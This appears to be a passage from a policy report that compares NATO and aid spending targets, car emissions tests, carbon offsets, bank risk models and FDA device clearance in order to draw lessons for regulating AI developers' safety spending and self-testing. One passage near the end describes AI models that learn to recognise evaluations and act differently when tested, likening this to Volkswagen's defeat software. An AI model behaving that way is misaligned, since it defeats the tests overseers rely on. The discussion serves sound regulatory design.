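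The related part has no such limits. It covers critical infrastructure, network defence, civil preparedness, innovation and the arms industry, and the words "inter alia" leave the list open. OSW's *NATO summit in The Hague* (2025) adds roads and other infrastructure that both civilians and armies use. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute cited in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Sipri Report*, notes that NATO has given little guidance on the category's limits.

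Italian officials soon considered classifying a planned €13.5 billion bridge from the mainland to Sicily as a project of military importance, on the grounds that it would improve access to bases on the island. *In Italy a bridge to Sicily may offer piece to NATO* (Defense News, 2025) quotes an investment bank, which estimated that the bridge could provide 0.2% of GDP a year at the peak of construction, about an eighth of the whole 1.5%, and called this "opportunistic accounting". *Italy disavows plan to count massive Sicily bridge as NATO spending* (Kington, 2025) reports that the American ambassador to NATO objected publicly, and that Italy's transport ministry replied that the state had already financed the bridge in full and had earmarked no defence funds for it. Italy retreated because its most powerful ally complained, although the definition did not clearly exclude the bridge and no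 auditor had ruled on it.

Less conspicuous items have caused less trouble. The figures in UA.News' *Italy reports 2.8% of GDP spent on defense and security* (2026), which relays calculations by Defense News, show how Italy gets to its total for 2026:

| What Italy includes | Running total | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Army, navy and air force | €23.6 billion | 1.0% |
| Also the Carabinieri, a military police force, and other items in the regular defence budget | €32.4 billion | 1.4% |
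| Also industry ministry funds, missions abroad and EU money for cyber defence | €36.8 billion | 1.6% |
| Also pensions and other ministries' spending that NATO accepts | €48.3 billion | 2.1% |
| Also border control, counterterrorism, energy protection and crisis preparedness | about €64.4 billion | 2.8% |

Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, told parliament that defence and security spending would rise by 0.71 percentage points of GDP in 2026, but *Italy's Meloni urges NATO rethink on defence spending as Rome lifts outlays* (Balmer, 2026) reports that most of the increase is for domestic security, including some police duties. The three main armed services account for less than 40% of the total.

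Italy reached 2% the year before for a similar reason. According to IAI, an Italian research institute, the defence ministry's budget grew by 7% in 2025, and the rest of the increase came from recalculating items such as pensions and the deployable part of the Carabinieri. NATO's tables show Italy's reported spending rising by €12.6 billion that year, from €32.7 billion. Even if the ministry's budget had been the whole €32.7 billion, 7% of it would be only €2.3 billion, less than a fifth of the reported rise. The recalculation did not make Europe much safer, but it was not necessarily cheating, because NATO's definition allows both pensions and deployable police, and Italy may have reported too little before.

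NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) expects 17 members to meet the 1.5% guideline in 2026, the first full year after they agreed it, and only five to meet the 3.5% guideline. Some governments may have quickly expanded the related spending that counts towards the 1.5%, but more likely most of it already existed. ICDS points out that NATO's official figures do not track this spending by country, so outsiders cannot easily tell.

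### Spain's exception

Spain obtained separate treatment, which CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) describes as an exemption from the target. Its prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, argued that Spain could supply all the forces NATO asks of it for 2.1% of GDP. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, accepted that Spain could choose its own path but insisted that it would need to spend 3.5%. In effect, Spain asked to be held to a minimum level of forces instead of a minimum level of spending. The argument is reasonable, since spending is only a means to military capability, but it also suits Spain because nobody will know for years whether 2.1% was enough. Spain still rules out going above 2.1%, according to The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026).

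Spain's exemption has a modest direct effect on average spending. If every other European member and Canada reached 3.5% and Spain stayed at 2.1%, their combined average would be about 3.4%, using NATO's figures for the size of each economy in 2025. The larger risk is that others ask for the same terms. Even without an exemption, a country that counts existing projects towards its whole 1.5% target for defence-related spending avoids more new spending than the 1.4 points Spain avoids.

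### When NATO rejects a figure

NATO's staff sometimes reject part of the spending a government reports. Slovenia claimed to have spent 2.01% of GDP on defence in 2025, a real increase of 51% in one year. *Generalni sekretar Nata okaral Roberta Goloba* (2026) quotes a letter in which Rutte told the Slovenian prime minister that his government had reached that figure by counting projects outside the agreed definition. Without them the figure was about 1.6%, or roughly €300 million less, so NATO had rejected about a fifth of Slovenia's claim.

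The letter did not name the projects. Dnevnik.hr's *Rutte žestoko udario po Sloveniji* reports that the dispute was mainly about investments by other ministries and state-owned companies. Slovenia defended a "broader understanding of security" that includes critical infrastructure, cybersecurity, energy and military mobility. Most of those belong in NATO's looser 1.5% category. Because that category existed alongside a stricter one, Slovenia had a respectable way to describe spending it had counted in the wrong category.

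Czechia had a similar dispute. Its prime minister, Andrej Babiš, said in Radio Prague International's *Czechia set to miss NATO’s 2% defense spending target* (2026) that the country had reported defence spending of 2.01% of GDP for 2025, but NATO had recognised only 1.85%. The gap was wider for 2026, when Czechia's figure was 2.06% and NATO's was 1.78%.

According to Topky.sk's *Rutte kritizuje obranné výdavky* (2026), Rutte then called the three countries' combined shortfall of $800 million marginal compared with the $571 billion that the European members and Canada had spent. He said all three had promised to pass 2% in 2026, but ICDS expects Slovenia to reach only 1.61%.

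### The target or the invasion

Spending by the European members and Canada grew by 33% in real terms between 2014 and 2022, and by 54% between 2022 and 2025, according to CSIS. That is about 3.6% a year under the 2% guideline alone and 15% a year after Russia invaded Ukraine. About seven points of the 54% come from Finland and Sweden joining the alliance, but growth still accelerated sharply. Most of the rise since 2014 is therefore due to the war rather than the target.

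Even the slower growth before 2022 is hard to attribute to the pledge. Members made it in 2014 in response to Russia's annexation of Crimea, which could have raised spending on its own. Finland and Sweden offer a rough comparison, because neither was a member or bound by the guideline before 2023. Their combined real spending rose by 50% between 2014 and 2022, faster than that of the members. Both are close to Russia, so they are a poor comparison for more distant members such as Portugal, but they show that a country that feels threatened can rearm without a target.

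The best evidence that the target affects governments is how closely their figures cluster around it. In NATO's estimates of June 2025, ten members spent between 2.00% and 2.02% of GDP that year, and nine of those had been below 2% the year before. Belgium went from 1.29% to 2.00% and Spain from 1.43% to 2.00%. A general fear of Russia would not lead so many governments to stop at the same number. The target, backed by American pressure, clearly influenced what they reported. It influenced what they actually spent somewhat less, since all three countries whose figures NATO later lowered were among the ten.

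Much of the spending was still genuine. CSIS calculates that the average share of members' defence budgets spent on equipment rose from 13% in 2014 to nearly 32% in 2025. Counting more pensions as defence spending would have lowered that share.

### The 0.7% target for aid

The aid target is older and has done worse. In 1970 the UN General Assembly called on rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in official development assistance. The United States never accepted the figure. The economists Michael Clemens and Todd Moss traced the target's history in 2005 and found that no government had agreed in a UN forum to reach 0.7%, though many had promised to move towards it. In 2024 the donors together gave 0.33%, and only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark met the target.

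The Development Assistance Committee, a group of donor governments at the OECD, decides what counts as aid. Aid must come from official agencies and go to countries on the committee's list or to approved international bodies. Its main objective must be the recipients' economic development and welfare, and it must be concessional, meaning that its terms are more generous than those of a commercial deal. The committee largely excludes military aid.

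The committee also lets donors count as aid food, shelter and some other support for refugees during their first 12 months in the donor's own country. The amount counted this way more than doubled when Ukrainians fled in 2022. The table uses the OECD's preliminary figures for the last three years.

| Year | Total aid | Spent on refugees inside donor countries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $186 billion | $12.8 billion | 6.9% |
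| 2022 | $204 billion | $29.3 billion | 14.4% |
| 2023 | $224 billion | $31.0 billion | 13.8% |
| 2024 | $212 billion | $27.8 billion | 13.1% |

Between 2021 and 2023, reported aid rose by $38 billion, and nearly half of the increase was spent on refugees inside the donor countries. Defenders of the rule that counts this spending as aid are right that refugees need help wherever they are and that countries deserve credit for taking them in, but most of these governments would have had to house the refugees anyway.

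Britain shows how much the rule can matter to one donor. In 2023 it reported aid of £15.3 billion, or 0.58% of national income, of which £4.3 billion went on refugees in Britain. Without them the ratio is

0.58% × (15.3 − 4.3) / 15.3 ≈ 0.42%

Germany first reached the 0.7% aid target in 2016, but about a quarter of its aid that year was spent on refugees within Germany. Without that spending, its aid was about 0.52% of gross national income.

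### Loans and debt relief

Until 2018, a donor that made a sufficiently cheap loan counted the full amount as aid when it paid the money out, then subtracted the repayments as they came in. Now it counts only the grant equivalent, which is the loan minus the present value of the repayments. Suppose a donor makes an interest-free loan of 100 to a lower-middle-income country, which will repay it all at once after ten years. The committee discounts such loans at 7% a year, so the donor reports 100 − 100/1.07¹⁰, or about 49.

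This is a large improvement on reporting 100, but the result depends heavily on the discount rate. A donor that can borrow at 3% gives up only about 26 by making the loan. The higher rate allows for the risk that the borrower defaults. But if the borrower gets into trouble and the donor forgives the debt, the donor can report further aid, as long as the total stays within the original value of the loan. Critics, including the former OECD aid statistician Simon Scott, say this counts the same risk twice.

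Debt relief has distorted the totals before. In 2005, debt relief, mainly for Iraq and Nigeria, made up more than a fifth of all reported aid. Much of that debt came from old export credits, which were unlikely to be repaid and had helped the donors' own companies sell abroad.

### Whether a loose aid target helps

Britain is also the best case for the view that a loose target still raises spending. Its aid rose from 0.56% of national income in 2012 to 0.7% in 2013, during deep cuts to other budgets and without an invasion to prompt the increase. Politicians had promised a specific figure, and officials found real programmes to spend the money on. Parliament wrote the target into law only in 2015.

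From 2021 the government reduced the aid target to 0.5% and treated it as a ceiling, so each pound spent on refugees in British hotels tended to displace a pound for projects abroad until the Treasury added some money. In 2025 it announced a further cut, to 0.3% by 2027, to pay for more defence. The law could not prevent either decision because it only requires ministers to explain a missed target to Parliament.

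Britain's choice between the two targets reflects what failure costs:

| | NATO | Foreign aid |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines eligible spending | The members, strictly for core defence and loosely for the rest | The donors, through the OECD committee |
| Who reports | Each defence ministry | Each donor government |
| Who checks | NATO staff, who can recognise less than a member claims | OECD statisticians check eligibility, and other donors review each one every few years |
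| What failure costs | Public criticism and the risk of losing American support | Public criticism |

The American threat is vague but serious. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a review of American forces in Europe and said that his country's "annual NATO dues" would depend on whether others met their targets. Poor countries have nothing comparable to withhold from a donor that misses its aid target.

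### What a developer would relabel first

Governments usually met these targets by counting large items from other budgets that had a plausible connection to the purpose, such as pensions, police, roads and housing for refugees, rather than by inventing spending. A developer facing a minimum safety share would probably do the same, starting with the protection of model weights from theft, then adding the monitoring of agents that customers use, content moderation, and training that makes a model's answers more reliable. It could then add staff costs and a share of the data centre, much as governments added pensions.

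NATO's core definition held up against Slovenia's claim because it lists exclusions and because NATO's own staff recalculated the total. A safety rule could likewise exclude ordinary security and legal compliance by name, and let an outside body recognise less spending than a developer reports. For mixed projects, the rule could follow NATO's treatment of airfields and count the safety component only where the developer can separate it. The equipment guideline is a useful check on how the money is divided, and a similar minimum could reserve part of the safety share for research on loss of control.

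The aid committee includes refugee costs in the total but publishes them separately, so anyone can quickly redo the British calculation without them. Separate reporting is an easy safeguard when the parties can't agree on what counts. The grant equivalent goes further by crediting a donor only with what it gives up. A similar rule for AI developers would subtract the commercial value of safety work from their credit, but someone would have to choose a figure for that value, which would be as contestable as the discount rate.

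NATO's timetable for checking figures would be harder to apply to AI. NATO corrected Slovenia's 2025 figure in May 2026. That delay is tolerable for an army that takes ten years to build, but a frontier developer could release several models before such a correction arrived. Outsiders could also challenge Italy's numbers because governments publish their budgets. Developers publish no comparable breakdown of their computing power, so the first audit of the share used for safety would have to start by establishing the total.

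## Credits and self-measurement in car, carbon and bank rules

NATO's staff could correct Slovenia's figure because they could recalculate it from the country's own spending. Regulators of cars, carbon emissions and banks often have less information, because the regulated company makes the measurement itself or pays someone else to do it. Researchers later checked the results in all three fields against independent data, so measured losses are available as well as simulated ones.

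### Cars that could run on ethanol

The United States requires each manufacturer's new cars to average a minimum number of miles per gallon. From the 1993 model year, manufacturers earned a credit for flexible-fuel vehicles, which can run on petrol or on E85, a blend of up to 85% ethanol. The formula assumed drivers would use E85 half the time and counted a gallon of E85 as 0.15 gallons of fuel.

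Suppose a car travels 20 miles on a gallon of petrol and 15 on a gallon of E85. The rule treated the second figure as 15/0.15, or 100 miles per gallon. With equal distances on each fuel, the official average was

1 / (0.5/20 + 0.5/100) ≈ 33 miles per gallon

If all of a manufacturer's cars did 20 miles per gallon, it could raise its official average to 21.2 by making one car in seven flexible-fuel. It got the credit even if no driver bought ethanol, and few drivers did. The Mackinac Center, an American free-market think tank, cites survey evidence that 75% of owners did not know their cars could run on ethanol. It adds that manufacturers sold 87% of these vehicles in states where at most 1% of filling stations carried E85, the ethanol blend they could use.

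In *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation* (2011), the economists Anderson and Sallee used the credit to estimate the cost of complying with the standard, which companies rarely disclose. They reasoned that a profit-seeking manufacturer will add ethanol equipment until gaining one more mile per gallon that way costs as much as gaining it through better engines or lighter bodies. Because the cost of the equipment is observable, they could infer the cost of the real improvements from it. In the example above, equipment at $100 per equipped car would average about $14 per car across the fleet, or about $12 for each mile per gallon gained.

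They estimated that raising the standard by one mile per gallon would have cost manufacturers $9 to $27 per vehicle. Genuine improvements were therefore cheap, and manufacturers still used the credit because it cost no more. The estimate applies only to small increases in the standard. It also relies on manufacturers that used the credit without reaching its limit. A manufacturer already at the limit might face much higher costs for real improvements.

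The credit could raise a manufacturer's average by at most 1.2 miles per gallon. Congress later lowered that limit in steps from the 2015 model year, and the credit ended in 2020. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs a parallel standard for greenhouse gases, replaced the assumption that drivers used E85 half the time with an estimate of actual use, about 14%.

### The laboratory and the road in Europe

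For many years, European regulators measured a car's fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions on rollers in a laboratory. Manufacturers supplied the test car and paid the testing company. They could fully charge the battery, choose favourable tyres and tape over gaps in the bodywork. The procedure allowed much of this.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, compared the official figures with fuel records from drivers and company fleets, which eventually covered about a million cars. In its 2016 edition, real emissions were about 9% above the official figure for cars from 2001 and 42% above it for cars from 2015. The official average for new cars fell from about 170 grams per kilometre to 120 over the same period. Applying the ICCT's gaps to these figures gives a rough estimate of what happened on the road:

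| Cars from | Official average | Gap | Estimated average on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 g/km | 9% | 185 g/km |
| 2015 | 120 g/km | 42% | 170 g/km |
| Change | −29% | | −8% |

Drivers who log their fuel are not typical, and some of the gap comes from air conditioning and fast driving, which the test left out. But these habits would have had to change enormously to explain why the gap more than quadrupled. The ICCT attributed the growth to manufacturers getting better at using the freedom the test gave them.

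Volkswagen went further and broke the law. It installed software in about 11 million diesel cars worldwide that used signals such as steering, speed and journey time to recognise a laboratory test. The software ran the full controls on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, during tests but reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit.

Regulators found out because researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, put portable equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted many times the limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015 under pressure from American regulators, who had refused to approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

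Europe's diesels also exceeded emissions limits on the road, even without such blatant software. In 2014 the ICCT analysed road measurements of 15 new diesel cars and found that, on average, they emitted about seven times the European limit for nitrogen oxides. From September 2017 the EU required new models to pass a road test with portable equipment. They could at first emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and from 2020 only 1.43 times that limit. Roadside sensors have since shown that diesels approved under the road test emit far less than earlier ones, though some still exceed the limit in conditions that the test covers poorly, such as hot weather.

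Official carbon dioxide figures for cars, by comparison, still come from a laboratory. The EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test in 2017, and the gap between official and real-world emissions shrank. But the ICCT found that the gap then grew again in Germany, from about 8% for cars from 2018 to 14% for those from 2022. The better test, which manufacturers run themselves, seems to have helped only until they learned to optimise for it.

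Cars sold in the EU now carry meters that report their fuel use. The European Commission's first results, for cars registered in 2021, showed plug-in hybrids emitting about 3.5 times the official figure, mainly because drivers charged them less often than the rules assumed. The US made the same mistake when its formula gave credit for cars that could run on ethanol, though drivers rarely used it. The EU has begun to lower the assumed share of electric driving and can base the new figure on measurements.

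### Carbon offsets and additionality

An offset credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. A company with an emissions limit can buy the credit and emit one more tonne. If the project would have gone ahead without the money from credits, it lacks additionality, and the sale raises global emissions.

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol created the largest offset programme, the Clean Development Mechanism. It issued credits to projects in developing countries, which sold them to companies in rich countries. To prove additionality, the developer of a wind farm estimated its rate of return with and without the credits. If the benchmark was 10%, a farm that expected 9% without them and 12% with them would pass. The national government, an outside auditor and the programme's board all reviewed the application, but the developer supplied the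 estimates and had a strong incentive to understate the return without credits.

Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?*, checked some of these claims without estimating any project's profit. They collected data on 1,346 Indian wind farms, of which 476 had registered for credits, and looked for pairs of registered and unregistered farms built in the same state and year. If the registered farm was larger, in a windier place and closer to the electricity grid than the unregistered one, they concluded that it would very likely have been built without credits.

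In one such pair, in Gujarat, a 91.8-megawatt wind farm at Jangi received credits in 2011. Ten miles away at Surajbari, another developer completed a 7.5-megawatt farm the same year without credits, although the site had weaker wind and was three miles farther from a substation. If the small farm was worth building without credits, the large one almost certainly was too.

Calel and colleagues found 257 farms like the one at Jangi, and these received 52% of the credits for Indian wind power. That share is a minimum, because a farm with no obviously worse neighbour might also have been built without the subsidy. A lottery would have given fewer credits to such projects. For the remaining farms to make up for the waste by inspiring others to build, each of their credits would have had to prevent 2.12 tonnes of emissions instead of one. That would mean they had prompted half of India's unsubsidised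 wind capacity. The method suits wind farms better than most projects, because a few visible features largely determine what a wind farm earns.

### How many credits were real

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. These studies compared the projects with a control group, their own earlier records or values from the scientific literature. The synthesis covers almost a billion credits, about a fifth of all those issued, and estimates that less than 16% of them represented real reductions.

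| Project | Share of credits that matched real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF₆, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No significant reduction found |
| Changes to forest management in the United States | No significant reduction found |

The synthesis counts the last two as zero, which is harsh, because a study can miss a small effect. On the other hand, many of the studies checked for only some kinds of overclaiming. The main cookstove study did not examine whether households would have bought the stoves anyway, and the average leaves out the chance that a protected forest later burns down. Probst and colleagues left the Indian wind farms out of the average because the study of them gives only a minimum for the waste. The overall 16%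 depends on which projects researchers studied, so it is a poor guide to any individual credit.

Credits that don't represent real cuts can greatly weaken a limit on a company's emissions. Suppose a company must cut 20 tonnes, cuts 10 itself and buys credits for the other 10. If 16% of the credits are real, emissions fall by 11.6 tonnes, although the company reports a cut of 20.

The reasons for the losses vary. In the American forests, the rules often compared a project with the average forest of the same type in its region. Landowners who already cut fewer trees than average could therefore earn credits without changing anything. Cookstove developers relied on surveys in which people tended to give the answer they thought the developer wanted. In a randomised trial of 187 Indian households, 40% of those that received a new stove kept using the old one, and the trial found no significant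 fall in firewood use.

Factories usually would not have destroyed industrial waste gases without carbon credits, since they had no other reason to pay for it. But some factories then produced more waste gas so that they could earn credits for destroying it. Two plants produced less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits, and plants in Russia suddenly produced more when doing so could earn them credits. In the Russian SF₆ projects, waste was up to 85 times the standard international estimate.

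A study of Chinese manufacturers suggests that even a genuine project can fail to reduce emissions. *Paying to pollute* (VoxDev, 2025), a summary by the economists Qiaoyi Chen, Nicholas Ryan and Daniel Xu, reports that companies selling offsets had forecast a 20% fall in their emissions. Their emissions instead rose by 49% over four years, compared with matched companies that did not take part. In the economists' model, 70% of the rise occurred because fast-growing companies were more likely to apply, and 30% because companies became more efficient and used the savings to produce more. This split depends on the model, and the study has not yet appeared in a journal.

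### The offset industry's reply

Verra, which runs the largest voluntary offset programme, disputes the forest studies. It argues that developers choose forests under unusual threat, so comparing them with other forests underestimates what the projects saved. The objection is serious because nobody can observe how many trees would have fallen without a project. Two research teams studied the same 26 projects and estimated that 10.5% and 18.5% of the credits represented real reductions. The more favourable team found 42% across its full sample, which would still mean that most credits represented no real reduction. The dispute over forests does not affect the results for wind farms or cookstoves.

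Cary Coglianese and the former EPA official Cynthia Giles make a different criticism, that auditors cannot make offsets credible when project developers hire them. Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* replies that companies pay for their own audits in almost every industry and that Verra's staff review each audit before issuing credits. Verra also suspended four auditors over 37 rice projects. The auditors' association says in *Caveat emptor* (2025) that its members only check whether a project followed the rules, and that issuing credits is the programme's responsibility. If that is right, even an honest audit would not have stopped the American forest owners, because they followed the rules.

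SOMO's *The carbon offset industry on trial* (2026) points out that developers earn money when a project wins approval and also pay its auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to keep the project going. Buyers also apply little pressure for quality. 10 New Insights in Climate Science's *Carbon credit markets* cites a study finding that most of the 20 largest corporate buyers consistently bought cheap, low-quality credits from 2020 to 2023.

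Verra's best defence is that it has since tightened its methods, including those for forests and cookstoves. The published studies mostly assess older rules. But Verra acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Accountability Report on the Voluntary Carbon Market* that it had not yet issued credits under some of its most important new methods, so those methods had no track record at the time.

Verra also asks who else would pay the auditor. In Gujarat, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment on industrial pollution audits with the state's environmental regulator. For a random group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants went on to reduce their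 pollution. Factories can still pay for the audits under such a system, as long as they do not choose the auditor or set the fee.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks must finance part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. The international minimum, set by the Basel Committee of central banks and supervisors, is

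capital / risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

Banks must hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, and national rules add buffers on top. Under the standard approach, the regulator fixes the weights. If loans to companies have a weight of 100%, a bank with €100 billion of such loans needs €8 billion of capital to meet the minimum. Since the reform known as Basel II, large banks have been able to use their own models to estimate the chance that each borrower defaults, and these estimates determine the weights. If the bank's models give an average weight of 50%, it has only €50 billion of risk-weighted assets and needs €4 billion. Its capital requirement has halved, although the minimum ratio is still 8%.

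The case for letting banks use their own risk models is that a flat risk weight requires the same capital for a safe loan as for a risky one, which encourages banks to choose the risky one because it pays more interest. A bank also knows its borrowers better than its supervisor does, but it gains if its estimates of their risk are too low.

*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) tested this on German loans up to 2012. Germany introduced the models in 2007, and supervisors approved them for one group of loans at a time. The same company could therefore have loans from two large banks, with only one of the loans under the new rules. Both banks estimated the company's chance of defaulting within a year, but only one could reduce its capital requirement with a low estimate.

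For the same company in the same year, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower when it affected the bank's capital requirement. At the median level of risk, that reduced the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Losses on loans under the models were similar to or higher than losses on other loans, so the loans were not safer. Their interest rates were also as high or higher, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk and charged for it. In a rough calculation, Behn and colleagues find that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

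The underestimates were larger at banks that were short of capital, and also where the rules let a bank estimate more of the inputs. The problem was worst in loans made after the reform; banks did not simply lower their risk estimates for existing borrowers when those loans moved to the new system. Behn and colleagues compare this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to optimise for it. A bank could underestimate its risk without anyone falsifying a number, for example by lending more where its model happened to be too optimistic.

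The study covers one country in an unusual period that included a financial crisis, although the results were fairly stable from year to year. It also does not show that the reform did more harm than good. Banks using the models increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others, which may have helped the economy, and Behn and colleagues did not weigh that benefit against the extra risk.

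### The 72.5% output floor

In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed a second minimum to limit how much capital banks could save by using their own models. Under this output floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the amount given by the standard approach. The bank in the example would have to count €72.5 billion instead of €50 billion, so it would need €5.8 billion of capital. Using its models would save it €2.2 billion of capital instead of €4 billion. If the models had produced €80 billion, the floor would have made no difference.

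The Basel Committee wanted the floor to reach its full level in 2027, then allowed another year because of the pandemic. The EU began in 2025 and will take until 2030. For the same bank, the European timetable works like this:

| Year | Floor | Minimum risk-weighted assets | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None | €50 billion | €4.0 billion |
| 2025 | 50% | €50 billion | €4.0 billion |
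| 2026 | 55% | €55 billion | €4.4 billion |
| 2027 | 60% | €60 billion | €4.8 billion |
| 2028 | 65% | €65 billion | €5.2 billion |
| 2029 | 70% | €70 billion | €5.6 billion |
| From 2030 | 72.5% | €72.5 billion | €5.8 billion |

Even then, temporary rules will weaken the floor. Until the end of 2032, the EU lets banks use lower standard weights for loans to many companies without a credit rating, and governments can allow the same for some mortgages. If the temporary weight for all the loans in the example were 65% instead of 100%, the floor would be 72.5% of €65 billion, or about €47 billion. That is less than the figure from the bank's models, so the floor would have no effect on this bank.

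Britain's regulator planned to introduce the rules in January 2025 but has postponed them three times, most recently to 1 January 2027. It partly blamed the last delay on uncertainty about what the United States would do. American regulators proposed a version with the floor in 2023, but banks campaigned hard against it and it never took effect. The officials who took over under President Trump set out to write a new one. The missing floor matters less in the United States than it would in Europe, because American law already makes the largest banks calculate their requirement both ways and meet the higher one.

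These delays resemble the competitor clauses in developers' safety policies. A government that waits for its rivals can defend each delay as reasonable, but nine years after the agreement the full 72.5% floor is not in force in the EU, Britain or the United States. The bank floor is well designed, but it has been delayed, so there is little evidence yet about its effects.

### Applying the repairs to developers' own tests

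Independent measurement under real conditions has the best record. Road tests cut diesel pollution where laboratory tests had failed. Similarly, in the cookstove studies, the method that directly metered fuel or stove use had the lowest risk of issuing too many credits.

For AI, the equivalent of a road test would be an outside test of the model customers use, with the same tools and safeguards. A developer controls many details of the tests it runs on itself, and it could prepare a model for a known test as carefully as a manufacturer prepared a car. Unlike someone who bought a Volkswagen, outside testers cannot be sure that a model running on the developer's computers is the same version other customers get. They would need anonymous accounts, and a regulator would need the right to inspect the version in use.

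Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests during training without its developer intending it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported models whose written reasoning sometimes included remarks that they were probably being evaluated. Punishing dishonest companies would therefore not be enough. Testers would also need tasks that look like ordinary work, and records of how the model behaves in real use.

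The ethanol credit suggests that a developer should get credit for a safeguard only to the extent that it operates in practice. A filter that most business customers switch off does little for safety, just as a car that can run on ethanol does little to reduce petrol use if its driver fills it with petrol. Regulators should also be careful about rewarding developers for each fault they find and fix, because the refrigerant factories showed that a company can produce more of a problem when it is paid to solve it.

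A regulator can instead limit total credits, on the assumption that some will be false. Under the 1.2-mile limit, a manufacturer could not avoid the whole standard, however many ethanol cars it built. California lets offsets cover at most 4% of a company's emissions for 2021 to 2025 and 6% for 2026 to 2030. Under a safety spending floor of 25%, a regulator could let monitoring and other doubtful items count for at most 5 percentage points. Even if none of that work were additional, the credits could not reduce the floor below 20%, and the regulator would not have to decide which items were genuine.

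Tests have no common unit to limit in this way, but a regulator could adapt the output floor used for banks. It could assign each model a standard level of safeguards based on facts that are hard to dispute, such as its training compute and its access to other computers. The developer's own tests could then lower the requirement by at most one level. This would limit the damage from a mistaken or dishonest result while still rewarding the developer for a good one. Developers whose models really are safe would face stricter requirements than they need, as banks whose loans really are safe do under the output floor, but the regulator could let independent testers grant a larger reduction.

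The limit would have to apply separately to each model and each danger. The output floor applies to a bank's total, so a bank can offset a low estimate on one group of loans with cautious estimates on the rest.

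## Safety tests waived for products that resemble approved ones

The rules for cars and banks required a measurement every time, even if the company made it in a way that favoured itself. Other safety rules waive the test when a product is similar enough to one already on sale, or when its maker judges it safe. Some American rules for medical devices, food ingredients and aircraft work this way, and all three have long track records. The waivers began as a sensible way to avoid repeated work, since testing the same thing twice adds little safety.

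### Two routes for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices by risk. A high-risk device, such as a pacemaker, normally needs premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must use a clinical trial to show reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) explains that moderate-risk devices, such as powered wheelchairs, typically take a shorter route, named 510(k) after a section of the law. The manufacturer shows "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market, called the predicate, often with laboratory tests and no patients. The two devices must have the same intended use. Their technology can differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

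The manufacturer chooses which existing device to compare its product with, called the predicate, and FDA staff decide whether the two are similar enough. Many predicates came to market by the same route, so a chain of comparisons can go back decades. Congress set up the system in 1976 and let devices already on sale serve as the first predicates, although most had never undergone a federal safety review.

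*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced such chains for the meshes that surgeons use to support weak tissue. Eleven meshes each had more than 100 descendants. Two dated from before 1976, so the FDA's website had no safety information on them. Six lacked the public summary that the law requires. The summaries for the other three mentioned laboratory tests without giving results, and none presented clinical data. The manufacturers may have sent the FDA more information than it published, but surgeons could not have checked that information.

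A chain of approvals can also include a product that is later recalled. In 1998 the FDA cleared a mesh sling for urinary incontinence partly because it resembled ProteGen, a sling made by Boston Scientific. The company recalled ProteGen a year later because of injuries to patients. The newer sling used a different material and did not necessarily share the fault, but it stayed on sale even though part of the basis for clearing it was gone.

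The law rules out a predicate only if the FDA itself took it off the market or a court found it unlawful. Manufacturers carry out most recalls themselves, so a device can remain a valid predicate even after a Class I recall, the most serious kind. Changing this would take an act of Congress, according to Joseph Ross, a professor of medicine quoted by Medical Xpress (2023).

### What the recall figures can show

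*Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) is the best-known criticism of the shorter route. It covers 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered potentially life-threatening or very serious. Eighty of the devices (71%) had come through 510(k), 21 (19%) had premarket approval, and eight (7%) were exempt from review.

The 71% sounds damning until one knows how many devices take each route. Dubin and colleagues counted every device that entered the market between 2008 and 2017 and followed recalls to the end of 2019:

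| | 510(k) | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Share of all devices | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| Recalled at least once | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Class I recall | 0.8% | 5.2% |

After allowing for time on the market, the devices with full approval had 2.7 times the hazard of a recall and 7.3 times the hazard of a Class I recall. Devices that need full approval, such as pacemakers, can kill when they fail, and the FDA more often requires studies of them after they go on sale, so it is also more likely to find faults. The clinical trials themselves don't make devices more dangerous. We can't learn from either study how many recalls a trial would have prevented among the devices that skipped one.

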